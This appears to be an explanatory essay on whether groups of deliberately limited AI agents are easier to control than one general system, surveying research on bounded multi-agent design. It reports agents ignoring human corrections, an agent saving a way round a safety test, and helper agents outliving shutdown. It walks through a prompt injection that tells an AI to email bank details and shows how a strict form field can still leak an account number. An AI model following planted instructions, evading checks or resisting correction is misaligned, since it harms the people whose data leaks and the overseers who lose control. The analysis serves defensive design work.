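# Are groups of limited AI agents easier to control, or do they adapt and mutate beyond their limits?

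## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. Ordinary software connects the model to tools, files and a memory. Developers have begun to run such agents in groups. Some researchers think a group of deliberately limited agents is easier to control than one system that can do everything. Others expect groups to change during use, pass the changes on to copies, and behave in ways that nobody planned.

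### One assistant becomes four agents

A monolithic system is one general model with all the capabilities, information and permissions that a task requires. An example would be a single assistant that a company's staff rely on to read contracts, write code, browse the web and send email, and that holds every password it needs for these jobs.

The company then replaces the assistant with four agents. A planner splits each request into parts, assigns them and combines the results. A document reader can open customer files but cannot reach the internet. A coder writes and runs programs in a sealed test environment and has no access to the customer files. A checker compares the finished work with the original request and can refuse to release it. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design as an alternative to monolithic models.

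Each of the four is an agent because it works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, observing the outcome and planning again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use that loop to distinguish agents from other systems in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework they wrote for the Australian government. A script that puts every contract through the same fixed stages is not an agent, even if a language model does the work at each stage. An agent, as defined in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), also works with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents.

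The four agents together form a multi-agent system, meaning several agents whose joint behaviour depends on how they interact. Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can open. An interface is a narrower kind of link, a defined channel for messages, data or requests where the company can log or block what passes. When the reader hands the planner a form with fixed fields, the form is an interface. If all four agents can also write to one shared drive, the drive links them too, though quite possibly nobody thought of it as a channel between agents.

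The planner, or orchestrator, is the agent or program that divides a task and combines the results. Because it needs some view of the whole job, it is also where the old assistant's powers are most likely to collect again. Hyland and colleagues therefore want orchestrators to have limits of their own.

In the full version of their paper, Hyland and colleagues call an agent "bounded", relative to a set of goals, when some constraint on its information, architecture, resources or available actions keeps it from attaining all of those goals perfectly or without cost. A calculator, for example, is bounded if the goal is to prove a theorem, even though it is nearly perfect at arithmetic. Taken literally, this definition covers every agent ever built, including the company's old assistant. The four new agents differ from the old assistant because somebody chose their limits. For this dispute, then,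 a bounded agent is one whose designers deliberately restricted its information, skills, resources or permitted actions. A bounded multi-agent system connects such agents through designed interfaces so that the group does what no member can do alone.

Some of these limits are hard, like the reader's lack of an internet connection. Others are soft, like a penalty for certain actions, and an agent can exceed them if its goal seems worth it.

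### Control, and three meanings of "stable"

Control here means people's ability to predict, limit, correct and stop a system. A manager at the company has control to the extent that she can predict what the agents will do with an unusual contract, keep customer data where it belongs, correct a wrong instruction, and stop all four agents. If the planner has launched helper agents, they may keep running after someone shuts the planner down. Reid and colleagues describe this failure and recommend a shutdown signal that travels down the chain.

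Standards bodies use a related idea of control. ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers how a system's state is observed, how control is transferred and what resources the transfer takes. BSI, the British standards body, describes intervention as a transfer of control between an AI system and "a human or another external agent", which allows a machine to be the one taking control. But the dispute about groups of agents is about human control, so an agent that can stop a coding agent adds to control only if a person can rely on it and overrule it.

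Control also comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A company that needs a week to find out why its agents ignore a correction is far from that point, but it has less control than it thought.

"Stable" causes more confusion, because people use it for three different properties.

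It can mean that capabilities do not grow, so the system can do no more next month than it could on the day of the test. Bounded agents do not have this property by definition. Hyland and colleagues say in a footnote that their notion of bounds concerns capabilities rather than the ability to learn, and their chess example shows why the distinction matters. One program plays by looking up positions in a stored table, and another calculates ahead with a chess engine. More memory and more recorded games improve only the lookup program, and extra thinking time improves only the engine. A limit therefore keeps capability from growing only if it restricts the resource through which that particular agent improves. For an agent that writes notes to itself, that resource is memory, so a cap on computing time may not stop the growth.

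"Stable" can also mean that a system's behaviour does not drift, or gradually depart from what it did when its developers tested it. A system can drift without gaining any new ability. Reid and colleagues give a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find.

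Last, "stable" can mean that the system recovers after a disturbance such as a false document or a crashed tool, either on its own or because operators can restore an earlier saved state. Hyland and colleagues list recoverability as an open problem, by which they mean that people can detect, contain, reverse and repair failures. The AI Village group did badly by this measure, since a human had to end the search.

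A system can have any one of these properties without the others. The coder might gain a new tool every week and still follow its instructions exactly. Stability can also reduce people's control over a group, as when the group has settled on a false belief and resists correction.

### Changes in an agent, in its copies and in the group

Claims that agents "adapt and mutate" run together several processes with different causes.

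**Self-adaptation** is a change that a running system makes to its own memory, tools, workflow, instructions or weights (the learned numbers inside the model). Suppose the company's document reader finds that one supplier's contracts always have the same payment terms, and stores a note to skip the payment terms page in future. The note saves time until the supplier changes its terms. Only this reader has changed, and deleting the note undoes the change.

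**Mutation** is a change, accidental or deliberate, in something that later agents receive as a copy. Suppose the company starts ten more coders from one specification, which holds the instructions, the list of tools and a store of saved procedures. If an existing coder has already found a way round a slow safety test and saved it in that store, every coder started afterwards skips the test too. An engineer's typing error could do the same damage. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in a shared specification can repeat identically across a whole population of agents and make them fail together, which has no parallel among employees who think independently. Evolution requires mutation and also selection, in which some variants get copied or kept more often than others.

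Self-adaptation becomes mutation when a change is copied to other agents. For example, a shortcut that one coding agent keeps in its private memory is self-adaptation, but it is a mutation once it enters the specification that all the agents share.

**Unplanned group behaviour** can arise even when no individual agent changes. For example, the reader summarises a contract correctly but leaves out that it is a draft. The planner takes the summary for the final terms, the coder writes a billing program to match, and the checker confirms that the program bills the customer under the contract, as requested. The company now charges prices that nobody agreed to, yet all four agents would still pass their individual tests. Such failures are common. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between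 agents.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives a formal result in the same direction. It models an agent as a fixed language model that sends programs to a computer and reads back the results. An agent counts as unsafe on an input if it ever asks the computer to run a program from a dangerous class. The paper shows that agents that can each be proved safe on their own may still behave unsafely as a group, even though the models never change. The theorem establishes that such groups are possible, but it cannot show how often an ordinary company would build one.

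The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Wiping the reader's memory every night would remove the harmful note. Requiring a human signature on each new version of the specification would give someone the chance to catch the skipped test. Neither measure would address the billing error. The company would have to run all four agents together, over many rounds and on realistic work, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

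### Two claims that evidence could count against

The first claim is that, for the same task and budget, people can predict, limit, correct and stop a well-designed bounded multi-agent system more easily than a monolithic one. Many harms require several abilities at once, and a designer can keep those abilities in separate agents. Hyland and colleagues call such systems inherently safer, but they do not say that these are preferable in all circumstances. The claim would be weaker if, in matched tests, the group leaked as much data as the single system, or if its operators noticed errors no sooner and took longer to stop it. Hyland and colleagues list such comparisons as work still to do, so the claim remains a well-argued hypothesis.

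The opposing claim is that limiting individual agents does not keep the group within limits, because agents adapt, pass on changes and interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They add that steady patterns of interaction can suddenly break down as agents adjust to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a starker claim, that capable agents may together produce disastrous outcomes even when they are aligned (they pursue what people intend) and have almost the same objectives.

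This opposing claim has a weak and a strong reading, and much of the apparent quarrel comes from sliding between them. On the weak reading, limits on the members *may* fail to carry over to the group. A single counterexample proves that, and the proponents of bounded systems already accept it. Hyland and colleagues write it as a formula. Let $P_1, \ldots, P_n$ be the guarantees that the individual agents satisfy, and $G$ the property wanted of the whole system. Then in general

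$$P_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge P_n \nRightarrow G,$$

which means that all the local guarantees can hold while the global one fails. The formula does not exclude designs in which $G$ does follow, and Hyland and colleagues want theorems that identify them.

The strong reading is that groups of agents *usually* exceed their limits if they run for long enough. Only this reading conflicts with the case for bounded systems. Incidents alone can't establish it, however many there are, because we would also need some count of the groups that stayed within their limits. Evidence against it would include groups that kept a memory, worked for months on changing tasks and stayed within their tested range, or a finding that groups exceed their limits no more often than single agents doing the same work.

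Both claims can be true if they describe differently built systems. In a strict build of the company's system, the agents start each task with an empty memory, exchange forms with fixed fields, share no drive, and follow a specification that only a named engineer can change. In a looser build, the same four agents start with the same permissions but keep memories between tasks, write to each other in free text, launch helpers, and rewrite their own procedures. The strict build might be easier to control than the old assistant, while the looser one exceeds its limits within a month. We could then infer little about the strict build from evidence about the looser one.

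The strict build cannot learn from past mistakes, and it will stall on documents that do not fit the form. Reid and colleagues report the same drawback in industry, where tight limits on an agent make it less flexible in solving problems. The serious disagreement is therefore over whether companies can get enough useful work out of the strict build to leave it strict, and whether its interfaces would keep the agents within their limits even then.

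### Groups of agents in 2026

Designed groups were still uncommon in the middle of 2026. Reid and colleagues spoke with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and concluded that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools launch several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Elsewhere, agents working for different members of staff can come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code. These encounters are more like the shared drive than a designed group, and nobody has set limits on them.

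There are few common rules for AI agents. Guidance exists for organisations that run single agents, but no body has the authority to issue or revoke identities for all agents on the open internet. The *Singapore Consensus* names codifying good practice in managing agent risks as a research priority, which suggests that much of it has yet to be written down. The invented company could face this gap without changing anything itself. If a customer sends its own agent to query a bill, the system has five members, and the company governs only four of them. If something then goes wrong, liability is hard to assign because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it may be difficult to establish when and how a failure among several agents occurred.

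## Why might many limited agents be safer than one general system?

### From simple agents to services

The idea of building intelligence out of limited parts is much older than language models. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued in *Society of Mind* (1986) that human intelligence emerges from the structured interaction of many simple agents. Minsky wanted to explain minds. Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, later applied the idea to AI safety.

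Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, had mostly pictured a single agent that pursues its own goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and what they use them for, which is services, meaning tasks such as translating documents or designing machine parts. Since AI research also consists of tasks, AI systems could in time take those over, and developing new services would then be one of the services. Together, the systems could do whatever a generally intelligent machine could do, although none of them would be such a machine. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the role of "general" in artificial general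 intelligence (AGI).

In Drexler's picture, people guide improvements spread over many separate tools. This matters for safety because the older picture has an opaque agent that improves unseen by rewriting itself. Drexler added that agents that heavily modify themselves would lose their usefulness even as they became easier to build, because the world would probably already have superintelligent services by then.

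Drexler acknowledged that CAIS has risks, including that bad actors could use the services and that the services could make a dangerous AGI agent easier to build. He also presented the framework mainly as a description of how AI develops and only partly as a recommendation, so critics can object that AI will develop differently. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

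The fullest current statement of the case is the preprint by Hyland and colleagues, a position paper that argues for a direction of research and reports no experiments of its own. They deposited it in May 2026 in Oxford's repository, which lists it as unpublished and not peer reviewed.

Hyland and colleagues keep Drexler's modular design but want the modules to be full agents that can plan, interact and respond to incentives. For Drexler, agents were one kind of product among many. Hyland and colleagues think the change is necessary because people are already building agents and finding them useful. It also lets designers borrow from economics and law, since contracts, reputations and voting rules only work on parties that respond to incentives. However, an agent with incentives might have a reason to mislead other modules, which a program that only translates would not.

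### Four premises

The argument for using many limited agents assumes that serious harm usually requires several capabilities or permissions together. Designers could give these to different agents, which could then combine them only through channels that people can inspect and block. If this holds and the group can still do the work, the system is safer and still useful.

Set notation helps to show which part carries the most weight. Let $T$ be the capabilities and permissions that the task needs, $H$ those that some particular harm needs, and $C_i$ those that agent $i$ holds. The design goal is then

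$$T \subseteq C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_n \quad \text{and} \quad H \not\subseteq C_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

If $H$ contains something that is not in $T$, the easier remedy is to give that thing to nobody, and a single agent without it would do just as well. Splitting the work among several agents is necessary only when everything in $H$ is also in $T$. In that case the group as a whole holds everything the harm requires, and its safety depends on the channels between its members. The pieces coming together again is a separate problem, and Franco and Gershenson have proved that this can happen.

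**Causing harm requires several things at once.** This premise comes from computer security, where a thief needs both access to the data and a way to get it out. It is true of many harms but not all, since a program can wipe a customer database with only the permission to delete. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that a weak agent may be dangerous if it has excessive permissions.

The diagrams in the full paper instead assume that exceeding a single threshold can make unsafe behaviour possible. They plot a system's reasoning, knowledge, coding, planning, tools and verification on six axes, each with its own threshold. Hyland and colleagues notice the difference and add that in some domains a combination of limited amounts may be enough for harm, so designers would have to avoid certain combinations as well as stay below each threshold. If a harm needs only one permission, splitting the system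 does not prevent it, and somebody has to restrict the permission itself.

**Different agents can hold the permissions and skills that a harmful act requires.** Permissions are easy to divide because access to a folder or the internet is a setting in ordinary software outside the model, and an engineer can switch it off. Skills are harder to divide. An agent that can write a persuasive sales letter can also write a persuasive fraudulent one. Hyland and colleagues concede that useful and dangerous capabilities may not separate cleanly, and propose separating the stages of a harmful act instead: knowledge from authority, planning from execution, access from communication, and proposal from approval.

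They leave open whether anyone can limit one ability, such as the depth of an agent's planning, without the agent compensating in some other way, and whether it is more practical to build a narrow agent from scratch or to narrow a general one. If the company in the running example builds its planner, reader, coder and checker on the same large language model, each keeps most of that model's skills, and they differ mainly in what they are allowed to access. The premise is therefore much better supported for permissions than for skills.

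**People can inspect and block the channels between agents.** Agents work together through messages, tool calls and approvals, which ordinary software can record. The corresponding steps inside one large model, between reading a document and acting on it, are patterns of numbers that researchers struggle to translate into human concepts. Hyland and colleagues say a monitor could look for problems such as a planner that routes work around the verifier, a retriever that passes on private data nobody needs, a coder that adds unexplained network calls, or an executor that acts without an approved plan.

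A limited agent also needs a narrower check. An engineer tests whether inputs of class $X$ always produce outputs of class $Y$, rather than certifying everything that a general model might do. For the company's document reader, $X$ might be supplier contracts and $Y$ a form with a valid date, a currency and an amount. Software can easily confirm that the form contains a valid date, but somebody has to read the contract to confirm that it is the right one.

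The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends restricting message formats and authenticating each agent's identity so that planted instructions cannot spread from one agent to the next.

All this assumes that people can understand the agents' messages. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, hoped that a group of AIs would be easier to interpret than a single one because its members must pass information in some standard language. He suggested that limiting how much they can send might help further. Donald Hobson replied in a comment that tight limits force agents to send only what matters but also push them to compress their messages, and that a perfectly compressed message looks like noise to anyone who cannot decompress it. Hyland and colleagues list the same difficulty among their open problems. A company would do better to restrict the kinds of messages its agents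 can send one another than the length of those messages.

**The group stays competent.** Hyland and colleagues point to firms, scientific communities and multicellular organisms, all of which do things that no member could do alone. The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because employees are generalists. An accountant who isn't allowed to sign cheques still knows how to sign one. Firms are therefore better evidence that a group can work when its members have limited permissions than when they have limited abilities.

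The paper also describes how a general model can work out a procedure once, after which developers turn it into a narrow component, for instance by training a small model on it or writing it down as a stored skill. From then on, that component does the job. Because it does the same thing each time, its success rate, cost and ways of failing are easy to measure. The paper also cites research in which smaller models handled long chains of simple logical steps more reliably after someone broke the chains into short pieces. This approach should work well for routine tasks such as processing invoices. It helps less with tasks nobody has done before, since the general model then has to do the hard part every time.

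### Six places to limit an agent

Calling an agent "limited" is vague unless the writer specifies which parts of it are limited. Hyland and colleagues divide an agent into six components and list ways to limit each one. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Component | Ways to limit it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data perception | Restricted access to data, filters on inputs | The document reader can open one customer's contracts and no others |
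| Action and interaction | Fewer tools, permissions, structured protocols | The coder can run programs only in a sealed test environment |
| Memory and compression | Limits on context or capacity, deliberate forgetting | The reader begins each contract with an empty memory |
| Internal representations | Simplified or compressed models of the situation | A stock-control agent learns to represent a warehouse as twenty totals, and cannot tell one customer's order from another's |
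| Planning and compute | Training for short-term results, planning budgets, reward shaping | The planner can work out five steps and must then report back |
| Goals and preferences | Narrow tasks, penalties for side effects, regularisation (a pull towards simple or standard behaviour) | The checker only compares work with the request, and loses points for every file it changes |

A company that rents its language model from a developer can limit an agent's data, tools, memory length and computing budget, because these are set in the software around the model. It usually has far less control over how the model represents the world or what it was trained to prefer. Limiting one component also doesn't limit the others, so erasing an agent's memory each night protects very little if the agent can open every file in the morning.

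Limits also differ in how firmly they hold. Hard limits, such as permission systems, fixed computing budgets and bans on outside communication, put an action out of the agent's reach. Soft limits only put a price on it. Under the simplest kind of soft limit, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$U(a) - \lambda\, c(a),$$

where $U(a)$ measures how far the action serves the agent's goal, $c(a)$ measures the side effect that the designers want to discourage, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Suppose a sales agent loses 10 points for each unrequested email and gains 50 for a sale. If it expects four emails to secure the sale, it will send them, since it still comes out 10 points ahead. If the sale is worth 5,000 points, the penalty hardly registers. So a soft limit is weakest when the stakes are highest, unless the designers foresaw those stakes when they set the price. Hyland and colleagues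 also count incentives to "satisfice" as soft limits. An agent that satisfices stops at the first option that is good enough and does not search for the best.

Soft limits are still useful because designers rarely write down exactly what they want, and an agent that optimises without restraint will find the gaps in its stated objective. Hyland and colleagues argue that limited agents behave as if their strategies were regularised, which hedges against errors in the objective. The problem with hard limits is that somebody has to decide in advance what the agent may do.

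*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a way to make that decision for business software. Designers turn each operation into an explicit, versioned and auditable "typed action contract" before they let a planning model see it. A refund contract, for example, might accept only a valid order number and an amount up to £50. The agent then cannot refund £5,000 at once, however a request is worded, but it could still issue a hundred refunds of £50. Designers therefore also need what *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls a risk budget, a cap on the total tool calls, spending or outside changes over a whole task.

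### Private data, untrusted pages and outgoing messages

The best-developed example in the case for bounded systems is an assistant that can read private data, read web pages that anyone might have written, and send messages to the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

A manager asks the company's old assistant, which has every permission, to look up a supplier's current prices and write to a customer about them. The price page contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI reading it to email the company's bank details to a certain address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the model was only supposed to read. Language models receive both instructions and reading material as text, and they sometimes confuse the two. The assistant already has access to the bank details and an email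 account, so only its judgement can stop it from sending the details.

Removing any one of the three permissions would stop this particular theft. Without private data, the assistant has nothing worth stealing, although the attacker might still get it to send spam. Without outgoing messages, the planted text can spoil the assistant's answer to the manager but cannot get the bank details out. Without untrusted pages, the attacker has no way to reach the assistant. But the assistant needs all three to answer the manager's request if the reply has to draw on the customer's own contract, so the company cannot simply remove one.

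Hyland and colleagues would split the job. One agent reads the web pages in a sealed environment. A second reads the private files and produces summaries under a restrictive contract. A third sends messages, but receives only approved content. A verifier checks what passes between them. If the planted text takes over the web agent completely, that agent still has never seen the bank details and has no email account. To cause the leak, the attacker must get an instruction through the verifier to the agent with the private files, and then get the answer through the verifier again on its way out.

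How hard that is depends on what each agent is allowed to pass on. If the web agent returns free text, it can include the planted instruction in its summary, but a form with fields only for a product code, a price and a date leaves no room for it. Outgoing messages also need rules, such as a fixed list of recipients, or the verifier may approve a harmless-looking letter to the wrong person.

What other agents send to the web agent is easier to overlook. To look up a page, an agent has to send a request, which whoever runs the website can read. If the planner puts a customer's name and contract price into a search query, it has leaked them without sending an email. The company's inbox causes a similar problem. It is private, but anyone can write to it, so an agent that reads the mail has two of the three permissions even if it never opens a web page.

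An agent can leak a secret even through a strict form. A price field that accepts eight digits, such as 412,907.63, has room for a British bank account number. If the company accepts only prices below £1,000, the field has 100,000 possible values, or about 17 bits. An account number takes about 27 bits, so two messages would be enough to send it. Tighter fields slow a leak but don't stop it, which is why Hyland and colleagues include limits on the rate of messages among the things an interface can enforce, along with logging, filtering and blocking.

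The benefit, in the paper's words, is that the unsafe path requires "a failure of the interface policy, not merely a failure of model judgment". This is a real improvement when the policy is ordinary software, because a rule that accepts only numbers below 1,000 rejects any other input, however persuasively it is worded. The improvement is smaller if the verifier is a language model that reads free text, because planted text may mislead the verifier too. The company also loses more information as it replaces more text with forms. If the supplier announces on its page that a strike will delay all deliveries until March, the form has no field for that, and the customer never hears about it.

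### Would anyone choose the limited system?

The lost news of the strike illustrates a common complaint that useful work often can't be divided into compartments. Hyland and colleagues accept that open-ended research, complex strategic planning and work across several fields may be hard to divide. Very specialised agents can also be brittle when conditions change, and they cite evidence that training a model on a narrow task can induce harmful behaviour on unfamiliar problems. They suggest that designers give general abilities only to the few components that need them, and build narrow agents that can recognise when a problem is beyond them. But an agent often needs some knowledge outside its specialty to recognise this, so it is unclear how narrow it can be.

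Drexler argued instead that a system can have a narrow task and still know a great deal. A translation system, for example, benefits from wide knowledge of the world, but its task is still only to translate. Hyland and colleagues similarly say that a powerful planner may be acceptable if it has no authority to carry out its plans. Limiting what a system may do seems the more promising approach for current models, because their permissions are much easier to restrict than their knowledge.

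Efficiency is a harder objection, because there is some evidence against groups. A single agent keeps the whole problem in one context, the text that the model takes into account at once. It can also store and reuse its intermediate calculations, while a group has to write and read messages and repeat background. Hyland and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tran and Kiela, which found that single agents outperform groups on questions that require several linked facts when both get the same budget for thinking. *AGIs as collectives* offers the intuition that the parts of a single system fit each other closely because training shapes them together. For a similar reason, it suggests, a person with a brain twice the size would be much cleverer than two ordinary people working together.

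Hyland and colleagues reply that groups do better when the work divides into parallel parts or distinct roles, or when one agent should challenge another, while single agents do better when each step depends on the last. Groups can also save resources by using small models for jobs that don't need a giant one, although coordination may use more than the small models save. Overall, the researchers expect groups to have less general capability for the same computing power, but think the safety is "well worth the cost".

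They give no figure for that cost, and some of it comes from the safety measures themselves. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that stronger coordination controls can reduce parallelism and autonomy, and may create single points of failure. But parallel work is one of the main reasons to use a group. A loosely supervised group may well be faster than a single agent, but strict supervision may remove that advantage, so a buyer can learn little about a strictly supervised group's speed from a benchmark of a loosely supervised one.

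Developers have strong commercial reasons to build one product that serves many purposes, collects the data in one place and improves predictably as they make it larger. A bounded system needs shared standards, agreed interfaces and often several owners, and writing standards earns little money. Hyland and colleagues admit that this has drawn resources away from alternatives. They hope that enough researchers will take up the work, and they suggest that specialised systems may carry lighter duties under the EU's AI Act, because its heaviest obligations fall on broad general-purpose models. That would give companies less reason to switch to specialised agents if those agents all ran on one of those models.

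Hyland and colleagues' last reply is that groups of agents are coming whatever happens. They expect more work to move to small models on local devices as demand for computing outgrows supply, and companies have published common protocols that let agents find and pay one another. This is plausible, but lower costs favour small, numerous agents without favouring narrow permissions or interfaces that somebody checks. Hyland and colleagues themselves warn that today's agent ecosystems grew up around systems that nobody designed to be bounded. Left alone, the market may well produce many agents without bounding them.

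### Is a system safer because it is less of an agent?

Some of the case for limited agents relies on the more general idea that a system with less drive and less scope is less dangerous. Ngo and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, debated this idea in May 2020.

Their argument began from Ngo's *AGIs as collectives*, which compares a single AGI with a group of AIs that can do the same amount of intellectual work. Each member of the group is generally intelligent, not limited to one role, and some might have very ambitious goals. Ngo thought the group would probably be less goal-directed than the single system, because its members might work towards different goals, but that competition between them could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. The group might also be harder to correct. Developers can give a single system new goals by retraining it on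 a new objective. In a group, they first have to work out which member deserves credit for a result, and an agent that tries out a new skill may get in the others' way, lose reward for it and give up. Ngo ended undecided, and thought that how developers trained the members would matter more than whether there was one system or many.

Wei Dai asked Ngo what he meant by "safer". Ngo answered that the main arguments for expecting AGI to be dangerous assume that it has properties such as agency, unbounded goals, opacity, and the desire and ability to improve itself. The less a system has of these properties, the less the arguments apply to it. He said this reasoning could fail because risk might not fall steadily as the properties weaken, or might not fall at all until they drop below some threshold. He did not worry much about either possibility, since nobody could yet say precisely what agency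 is.

Wei Dai did not accept that making a system less agentic in itself makes it safer. He argued that there are many separate routes to a bad outcome, that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe whether or not they are highly agentic, and that at best a few very specific designs are both feasible and safe, some of which might be quite agentic. Ngo replied that hardly anyone had examined most of these other routes critically, and that whoever proposes a way for the world to end carries the burden of proof. Wei Dai thought the burden lay on the other side, because humanity's capacity to damage itself has so far grown with its power, and superhuman AI would be more powerful than anything before it.

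The case for bounded systems does not depend entirely on this dispute. The argument about private data, untrusted pages and outgoing messages relies on blocking the path to one specific harm, which would work equally well if the agents were highly goal-directed. But Hyland and colleagues also claim that narrow agents are less likely to scheme or have hidden goals, because their capabilities are limited. This claim is close to Ngo's inference, and Wei Dai's objection applies to it. A group of narrow agents might have no hidden goals and still do serious damage by serving an owner who wants the wrong thing.

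## Do limits on each agent limit what the group can do?

A bounded multi-agent system is worth building only if the group can do things that none of its members can. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the first AI with general ability may be a network of agents, none of which is general. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and by AGI they mean a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform.

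### A general system with no general member

The hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of current models. A model that solves problems at PhD level can make embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. Developers add to the unevenness when they turn a model into an agent, because the software they build around it usually suits one field at the expense of others. The result is many agents with different strengths and tools.

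Once these agents can find and message one another, an agent that is bad at a task can pass it to one with more skill or a better tool. If no agent is good enough, the group can break the task into smaller parts, restate it, or put several agents on it together. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think that shared protocols for finding and messaging other agents may do as much to produce general ability as the agents' own skills do.

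Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. Agent A divides the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent in it can.

But much of what the group adds here is access to tools rather than skill. If agent C runs on a large language model, it could probably write the analysis code itself but has nowhere to run it. Cutting an agent off from the internet achieves little if another agent will look things up for it.

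The economic reason to expect such networks is that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to cost slightly less. Demand then produces many narrow agents, and progress comes from dividing work among them more effectively.

This explains why there would be many specialists, but not why anyone would connect them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the network will stay sparse as long as agents are expensive to deploy. They warn that if common standards make deployment nearly free, the network could grow faster than its safety measures.

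Single models have also improved since they wrote. They cited an estimate that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. METR, which made that estimate, reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in its May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At that pace, a single model may become general before any network does.

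Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could form gradually or suddenly, for instance when somebody introduces an orchestrator that is better at assigning tasks. It might not need an orchestrator, since agents could ask each other for help or buy it in a market. Some members could be human. A group with capable people in it can already do whatever those people can, so Tomašev and colleagues count such a group as a patchwork AGI only if the agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow or physical jobs.

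The change could also go unnoticed because there would be no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the hardest tasks that groups can solve, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters form in the message traffic.

### Why the group's usefulness is also the danger

Hyland and colleagues, like Tomašev and colleagues, rely on the fact that a group can do more than any of its members. A group can therefore be useful even though no member is powerful enough to be dangerous. But the group itself can still be dangerous, because delegation works as well for committing fraud as for writing a financial report.

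Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single system, because people can regulate dealings between agents more easily than what happens inside a model. They propose controlled markets to regulate those dealings.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a very small formal model of the danger. Its rules have the form "whoever has everything in $S$ also gets everything in $T$", where $S$ and $T$ are sets of capabilities. The closure of a set of capabilities $A$ is found by applying every rule whose conditions $A$ meets, adding the results to $A$, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera calls $A$ safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

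Suppose there is only one rule, that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give the forbidden capability $f$. Then $\{u_1\}$ and $\{u_2\}$ are each safe, but $\{u_1, u_2\}$ is not. In a company, $u_1$ might be the ability to draft a payment, $u_2$ the authority to approve one, and $f$ the ability to make a payment that no person has seen.

The same idea gives a test for groups of any size. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the list of minimal dangerous combinations, those that become safe if any one item is removed. If agent $i$ has capabilities $A_i$ and each agent is safe alone, then

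$$\text{the group is unsafe} \iff B \subseteq A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_n \ \text{ for some } B \in \mathcal{B}.$$

Writing out the list is the hard part, because its length can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities. Spera also claims to prove that even recognising an entry on the list is computationally intractable. This seems mistaken, because one can check an entry by removing each of its items in turn and rerunning the closure, which the paper itself shows is fast.

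A more practical limitation is that the test pools everything the agents have. The formula leaves out the channels between them unless the designer lists an open channel as a condition for harm. Without that condition, the test gives the same result whether the agents exchange strict forms or chat freely. It is a sensible first check for a cautious designer, but it cannot show that a good interface stops the agents from combining what they have.

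Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure indicates how common such steps are in ordinary work, but not how often they lead to harm. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and the method is the subject of a provisional patent. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) provide independent evidence that the problem occurs with real models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, they found that models judged safe individually can do harm in combination.

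### What the capability diagrams assume

Hyland and colleagues plot an agent's scores on six axes arranged like the spokes of a wheel. A line joining the scores forms the agent's profile. A task's profile joins the scores the task requires, and a system can do the task if its own profile encloses the task's. A red "safety boundary" joins the thresholds for unsafe behaviour.

A monolithic model needs a large profile to cover many tasks, so it probably crosses the boundary somewhere. Two narrow agents can each stay inside it. Hyland and colleagues represent the group's profile as the convex hull of the two agents' profiles, which is the outline of a rubber band stretched around both. In their drawing, the hull encloses the task and stays within the boundary.

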